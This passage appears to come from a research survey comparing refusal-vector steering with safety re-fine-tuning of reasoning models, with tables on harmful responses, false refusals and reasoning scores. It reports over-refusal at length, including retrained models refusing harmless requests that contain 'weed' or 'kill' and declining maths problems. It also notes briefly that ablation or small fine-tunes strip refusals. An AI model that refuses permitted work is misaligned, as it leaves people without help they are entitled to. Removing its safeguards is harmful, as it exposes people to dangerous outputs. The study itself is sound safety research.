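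Each model should answer every problem several times. Suppose the test has $N$ problems and the model makes $k$ independent attempts at each, with and without steering. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$, and steering changes these chances little, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{Nk}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

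Suppose the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.15. On the 30 problems of one AIME year, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 10 points with one attempt per problem and 2.5 points with 16. On MATH500, it is 1.2 points with four attempts per problem. A single AIME run can therefore miss a large loss or show one that isn't there.

Experimenters should also compare results problem by problem, because an unchanged average can hide new errors. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering intended to improve reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also made some correct answers wrong.

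A steered model might fail a problem because it refuses, skips the CoT, repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, or reasons normally and makes a mistake. The test should count each of these outcomes separately, because they need different fixes and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. Refusals suggest a problem with the gate, for example, while loops suggest that the vector is too strong or is applied for too long. The test should also record the length of the CoT, because a model that reaches the same answers with twice as many tokens is slower and more expensive.

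The test should compare at least three placements of the vector, applying it to the prompt only, to the first token of the CoT, and to every token. With a 200-token prompt and a 10,000-token CoT, steering every token affects 51 times as many positions as steering the prompt. Removing the refusal direction typically lowered reasoning models' benchmark scores by 5% to 30%, but adding a vector could lower them by more or less than that, depending on the placement. Each placement needs its own coefficient, tuned to give the same ASR. Otherwise, prompt-only steering might preserve reasoning only because it was too weak to restore refusals. Each placement also needs a random vector of equal length as a control. In earlier experiments by Li, Hou and colleagues, gated steering worked best while the model processed the prompt, and continuing it during generation sometimes produced nonsense.

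A gate can check its condition once or throughout the CoT. Lee and colleagues describe a version of CAST that can switch on during generation and then stays on, but according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the official implementation checks only the prompt. Repeated checks could catch a CoT that becomes dangerous partway through, but they also give the gate more chances to switch on by mistake. If a gate wrongly triggered on 0.1% of tokens, independently each time, it would switch on at least once in 99.3% of harmless CoTs of 5,000 tokens.

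## Safety re-fine-tuning as the alternative

Safety re-fine-tuning changes the reasoning model's weights instead of its activations. Each training example has a request $x$, a CoT $y^{\text{cot}}$ and an answer $y^{\text{ans}}$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the example text more probable:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^{\text{cot}}, y_i^{\text{ans}} \mid x_i\big).$$

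Most methods share this loss and differ in who writes the examples and how much reasoning comes before the refusal.

### Short refusals and the safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, DirectRefusal, by adding the same short reasoning passage to existing refusals of harmful questions. They trained three 32B reasoning models on 1,000 of these examples for five epochs, updating all the weights. For comparison, they trained the same models on 1,000 SafeChain examples, which have a long CoT before the refusal. Each table cell gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, followed by its GPQA accuracy.

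| Model | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7% / 55.6% | 6.3% / 40.4% | 42.1% / 54.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% / 58.6% | 0.8% / 35.4% | 30.8% / 51.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% / 49.5% | 1.2% / 34.8% | 30.5% / 41.4% |

DirectRefusal stopped most harmful answers but lowered GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points. None of the retrained models still beat the Qwen instruct model that Huang and colleagues used as a reference, which scored 40.4%. The s1.1 model also dropped from 12 to 4 correct answers on the 30 AIME problems, and from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax.

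The training recipe may explain part of the safety tax. Its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is close to the 6 × 10⁻⁵ at which DeepSeek began distilling the 32B Qwen, so five epochs could overwrite a good deal of what the model learned in distillation. DirectRefusal also contains no harmless questions or mathematics to counteract the tendency to stop after a short thought.

After fine-tuning on SafeChain, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, but its harmful answers fell by only about a sixth. Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. One of their "harmful" questions asks for the f-word in Spanish, so a model could improve its safety score partly by refusing requests that many people would consider harmless.

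### Safety reasoning from a stronger model

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a stronger reasoning model write both the safety reasoning and the answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the full dataset as about 40,000 examples. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on it and report that this improved safety without lowering scores on six mathematics and coding tests. Results from Huang and colleagues contradict the claim of no loss for two of their three models.

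SafeChain's filtering may explain its weak effect. The teacher answers each prompt five times, and the prompt stays in the dataset only if a classifier accepts all five responses. If the teacher responds safely with probability $a$, the prompt is kept with probability $a^5$, which is 59% for $a = 0.9$ but only 3% for $a = 0.5$. The dataset therefore contains few of the prompts that the teacher often answers unsafely.

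Fine-tuning on SafeChain can even reduce the safety of a model that already refuses well. In *STAR-S* (2026), it lowered Qwen3-14B's safety score on plain harmful requests from 93.6% to 76.6%. Qwen3-14B is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger teacher also refuses better.

*STAR-1* (2025) uses far less data. A larger model writes reasoning that applies explicit safety policies, and a judge model selects the best 1,000 examples, all of them harmful requests. To limit over-refusal, *STAR-1* also had GPT-4o turn these into harmless requests with a similar structure, had R1 answer them, and kept only responses with full marks on every criterion. *SafeKey* (2025), which trains R1 distillations on the resulting data, reports 915 of these harmless examples. In *STAR-S*, training on the same data raised Qwen3-14B's score to 99.6%. Yin and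 colleagues reduced the number of examples further, to 700, by selecting them according to the size of the refusal cliff.

Jiang and colleagues also tried forcing the R1 models to begin with an empty CoT, which requires no training. This improved safety more than shortening or lengthening the CoT did. Some of the gain may be automatic, because an empty CoT can't contain anything unsafe, and 22.4% of the R1 models' normal responses on StrongReject combined an unsafe CoT with a safe answer. The intervention also removes the reasoning, so it would need a gate to turn it off for mathematics problems.

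### Training only the opening

*SAFEPATH* (2025) teaches the model to open its CoT with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful, and leaves the rest of the response to the model. The loss covers only the tokens $c_1, \dots, c_k$ of that phrase:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

The developers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on safety prompts alone and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on an even mix of safety and reasoning data. For both models, they report fewer harmful responses and a lower attack success rate (ASR) than with DirectRefusal or SafeChain.

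This is close to steering the first token, except that the intervention is stored in the weights. When Yang, Yu and colleagues inserted the same phrase without training, false refusals rose sharply, so a model that learns to write the phrase itself could have a similar problem.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use the reasoning model as its own teacher. They place an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They call this "refusal steering", but it involves no vector. A safety classifier filters the responses, and the model then trains on the accepted ones without the added instruction. The training set also includes the model's normal answers to harmless requests.

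Their theory explains why this might protect reasoning. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $a$ the probability that the classifier accepts a response, and $p^{+}$ the distribution over accepted responses only. For any training target $r$ that contains only accepted responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. The first term is the unavoidable price of the filter. The second is zero only if the target consists of the model's own accepted responses, so another model's writing usually adds to the total.

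On harmless prompts, ThinkSafe uses exactly that target. If the classifier accepts 98% of the model's answers to a set of math problems, filtering can change the target's accuracy by at most two points. Training may still move the model further from its original behavior than the target is. On harmful prompts, the added instruction changes what the model writes, so Lee, Park and colleagues prove an advantage over an outside teacher only under certain conditions.

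They also compared the training methods on R1 distillations with common tests. Each cell gives the result for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first and R1-Distill-Llama-8B second. The first column averages the rates of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the last averages scores on four reasoning tests, including AIME.

| Training | Harmful responses | False refusals, XSTest | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Reasoning average |
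|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% / 52.0% | 1.2% / 0.4% | 49.6% / 47.5% | 69.2% / 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 45.4% / 21.9% | 43.6% / 50.0% | 47.5% / 40.0% | 67.6% / 62.9% |
| SafeChain | 50.5% / 44.4% | 0.4% / 1.6% | 49.2% / 41.7% | 69.3% / 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 49.9% / 14.1% | 2.4% / 12.0% | 45.8% / 40.4% | 68.2% / 64.5% |
| SAFEPATH | 57.6% / 49.7% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 52.1% / 43.3% | 69.6% / 66.4% |
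| ThinkSafe | 39.2% / 24.9% | 0.4% / 1.6% | 51.3% / 48.8% | 69.6% / 67.6% |

In the 8B Llama, STAR-1 gave the fewest harmful responses but lowered average reasoning accuracy by three points and raised false refusals to 12%. ThinkSafe preserved the reasoning scores and kept false refusals rare, but a quarter of responses to harmful prompts were still harmful. With eight attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, a difference of about seven points is roughly twice its standard error, so the individual AIME losses suggest a real decline but do not establish one.

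ThinkSafe also depends on the reasoning in its refusals. When Lee, Park and colleagues removed that reasoning from the training examples, the 8B Llama's average reasoning score fell to 64.1%, and its combined rate of harmful responses and false refusals rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. The instruction to refuse matters too. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's combined rate from 19.6% to 4.5%, but training the model on its own filtered responses without that instruction raised the rate slightly, to 21.3%.

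The success with the 8B Llama is also evidence for the vector proposal. That model started from a base model, yet it writes refusals good enough to train on when a prompt tells it to refuse. It therefore seems able to refuse, although a vector may not trigger refusals as well as a written instruction does.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own style

In distribution-grounded refinement, Xie and colleagues prompt the target model to put each CoT and each answer from an existing safety dataset into its own words. They keep the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task.

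The test used s1.1-7B, which is not one of DeepSeek's distillations. The reasoning in the R1-ACT dataset always includes an explicit assessment of harm. Each cell gives the result with the original examples first, then the result with the rewritten ones.

| Training data | Reasoning average | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% / 48.7% | 99.5% / 96.3% |
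| STAR-1 | 40.7% / 44.1% | 98.4% / 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% / 42.3% | 98.4% / 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal but little for STAR-1, and the reasoning average stayed at least nine points below the starting level in every case. The absolute scores should be treated with caution, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH500 in the same test set-up, compared with 47% and 67% in the steering studies discussed earlier. The 5,000-token limit on reasoning and answer combined may also have cut off some long solutions.

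Xie and colleagues attribute the safety tax to the distance between the training text and the model's own style. Rewriting all 600 DirectRefusal examples instead of none raised MATH500 accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4% and made the model's solutions more like the original model's. But they measured similarity on those same MATH500 solutions, and a model that fails these problems will write different text whatever caused it to fail.

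They attribute the low similarity to the fact that the retrained models kept repeating safety phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". If this happened on MATH500, over-refusal is another cause of the safety tax, because the models declined to solve some of the problems. Counting refusals separately from wrong solutions would show how much of the tax comes from over-refusal.

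Xie and colleagues also found that training on ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. Like ThinkSafe's results, this suggests that training mostly activates an ability the model already has. However, it may activate a crude version that also refuses harmless requests. After training on the ten R1-ACT examples, which were all harmful requests, the model's score on XSTest, where a higher score means less over-refusal, fell from 100% to 43.8%. With all 959 examples, which include harmless requests, the score was 81.2%.

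### False refusals after retraining

False refusal rates on XSTest differ widely between studies of the same training method. The table gives the rates before and after training. Xie and colleagues count each partial refusal as half a refusal.

| Study | Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAFEPATH | 1.6% | 41.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 1.6% | 36.4% |
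| Lee, Park and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAFEPATH | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Lee, Park and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Own refusals, harmful requests only | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The high figures for the 7B Qwen distillation come from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), in which Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested whether models refuse a harmful aim that no single sentence states. They presented each of 100 AdvBench requests either in full or as separate pieces that the model had to combine. In some conditions they placed the pieces in long stretches of unrelated text. The final question was neutral and always the same. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, which meant it fulfilled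 the harmful aim.

Without retraining, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B responded safely to 72% of requests stated in full and 34% of requests it had to piece together. Retraining with either SAFEPATH or STAR-1 raised the safe response rate to 100% for requests stated in full. For requests the model had to piece together, the rate rose to 82% with SAFEPATH and 55% with STAR-1.

Even these numbers may overstate how safe the retrained models are, because a response counts as safe if it misunderstands the puzzle pieces or comes from a model that refuses anything alarming. Fu and colleagues ran a harmless version of the same puzzles on GPT-OSS-20B, which solved them almost perfectly. Running the same control on the two retrained models would show whether they recognise harmful aims or just refuse more often.

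Steering would also have difficulty with inferred aims. A vector applied at the first token of the CoT acts before the model has written out any reasoning about how the pieces fit together, and a gate that checks only the prompt may detect nothing clearly harmful. On this test, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort and 80.4% at high effort, which is a reason to check for harm again during the CoT.

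The conflict between Fu's and Lee's results for the same 7B model probably comes from how it was trained. Both studies measured almost the same false refusal rate before training, so their XSTest set-ups were probably similar. Lee, Park and colleagues trained every method with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additional matrices, and applied it to only two kinds of attention matrix. Their SAFEPATH model produced as many harmful responses as the untrained one, so it may hardly have learned the method. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, low-rank training on the original DirectRefusal data also left the share of safe responses unchanged at 38.3%. *SafeKey* reports that the 7B distillation learned more slowly than the others and was trained for twice as many epochs.

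Still, effective safety training does not have to cause over-refusal. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject to 0.3%, with 1.2% false refusals on XSTest. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used a similar recipe on the same model but trained only on refusals of harmful political requests, for up to 12 epochs. The model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but false refusals rose to 74%.

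The most obvious difference is the harmless data. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless answers from another model with the target model's own, which lowered false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also trained on pairs of closely related harmful and harmless requests. On new pairs, this cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

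Including harmless examples in the fine-tuning data does not always stop a model from refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 model that refused a harmless request because it contained "weed". Models trained with R1-ALT, the study's own method, sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained "kill".

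### Training from a steered teacher

Steering can also supply the training signal. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) adds a native refusal vector to an instruct model at every token, which makes the model refuse almost everything. An unsteered copy then learns from this steered teacher. SafeSteer therefore changes the weights through training, whereas SPECTRA calculates its weight edit directly.

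A teacher that refuses harmless requests would normally pass that fault on to the student, so Li, An and colleagues restrict what the student can learn. They let the teacher refuse 160 harmless instructions and compare its probability for each token, $p_t(v)$, with the original model's, $p_0(v)$. At each of the first five to seven positions, the 200 tokens with the largest ratio $p_t(v)/p_0(v)$ each get a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes make up the set $S$, which includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful".

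The student then writes its own responses to 100 harmful requests, eight for each, and training minimises

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

at every position, where $p_s$ is the student's probability. If the sum covered the whole vocabulary, the loss would be lowest when the student matched the teacher. For a small set $S$, setting the derivative of each term to zero gives

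$$\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)} + 1 = 0, \qquad p_s(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{e} \approx 0.37\,p_t(v).$$

The loss therefore moves the student only part of the way towards the teacher's refusals, which may help explain why the student is much milder.

Li, An and colleagues tested four instruct models. Average ASR over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 5.3% to 4.1% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average scores on five general tests changed by less than one point in all four models. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary lowered the average of the mathematics and coding scores by a further 0.4 to 3.9 points. These models already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about restoring refusals that a model has lost. None of the tests measured false refusals on borderline prompts.

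The same design could work with a transferred vector, using the distilled model with the instruct model's vector added as the teacher and the distilled model itself as the student. The tokens would need to be chosen carefully. When Li, An and colleagues used text generated by the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the vote, the chosen tokens were mostly line breaks, and training raised the ASR on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. Since a double line break can make an R1 distillation skip its CoT, a similar mistake could stop the model from reasoning.

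### Steering and training side by side

The table combines results from studies that used different prompts and judges, so the numbers in a row do not show which approach is better. The label in each cell gives the kind of model the evidence comes from, and "not measured" means that no study discussed here reports a measurement.

| | Steering with refusal vectors | Safety re-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
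| Refusals recovered | Reasoning models: vectors from instruct models cut ASR on StrongReject from 37% to 7% (8B Llama) and from 49% to 15% (7B Qwen) | Reasoning models: harmful responses on StrongReject fell from 54% to between 1% and 51% (8B Llama), depending on the method |
| Over-refusal | Other models only: on Alpaca, false refusals rose by 94 points with a full-strength fixed vector and by 0.2 with SPECTRA | Reasoning models: on XSTest, from almost no change to a rise of 72 points |
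| Reasoning scores | Other models only: MATH500 fell from 67% to 2% with a fixed vector in one model, but changed by at most two points with a learned map | Reasoning models: from almost no change to a loss of 39 points on average |
| Data | Reasoning models: up to 50 prompt pairs to locate the refusal heads, plus training for a gate | Reasoning models: 10 to about 40,000 examples, often about 1,000 |
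| Compute | Not measured | Reasoning models: 10 minutes on eight H200 cards (DirectRefusal, 32B model), or 3 hours on two H100 cards (ThinkSafe, 0.6B model) |
| Cost at run time | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ease of reversal | Not measured: the operator stops adding the vector | Not measured: the operator reloads the old weights or removes a separate LoRA adapter |
| Can someone with the weights drop the safeguard? | Not measured: leaving out the vector is enough | Reasoning models: directional ablation cut refusals in GPT-OSS-20B from 93% to 7% |

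Steering should add little computation at run time. An 8B model performs about eight billion multiplications per token. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 additions, while gated steering with a full learned matrix takes about 17 million multiplications per layer, or 0.2% of the total. Retraining adds no operations when it changes the weights directly. Either approach could add much more computation than this if it made the chain of thought longer.

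Steering is easier to adjust than training, because an operator can change its strength for one product without changing the model. But it offers no protection against a person who runs the weights on their own computer, because they can leave it out. Training offers somewhat more protection, since removing it takes some work, but Zhao and colleagues weakened the refusals of instruct models with as few as 50 examples. Neither method can stop a determined user of DeepSeek's distilled models, who can download the original weights.
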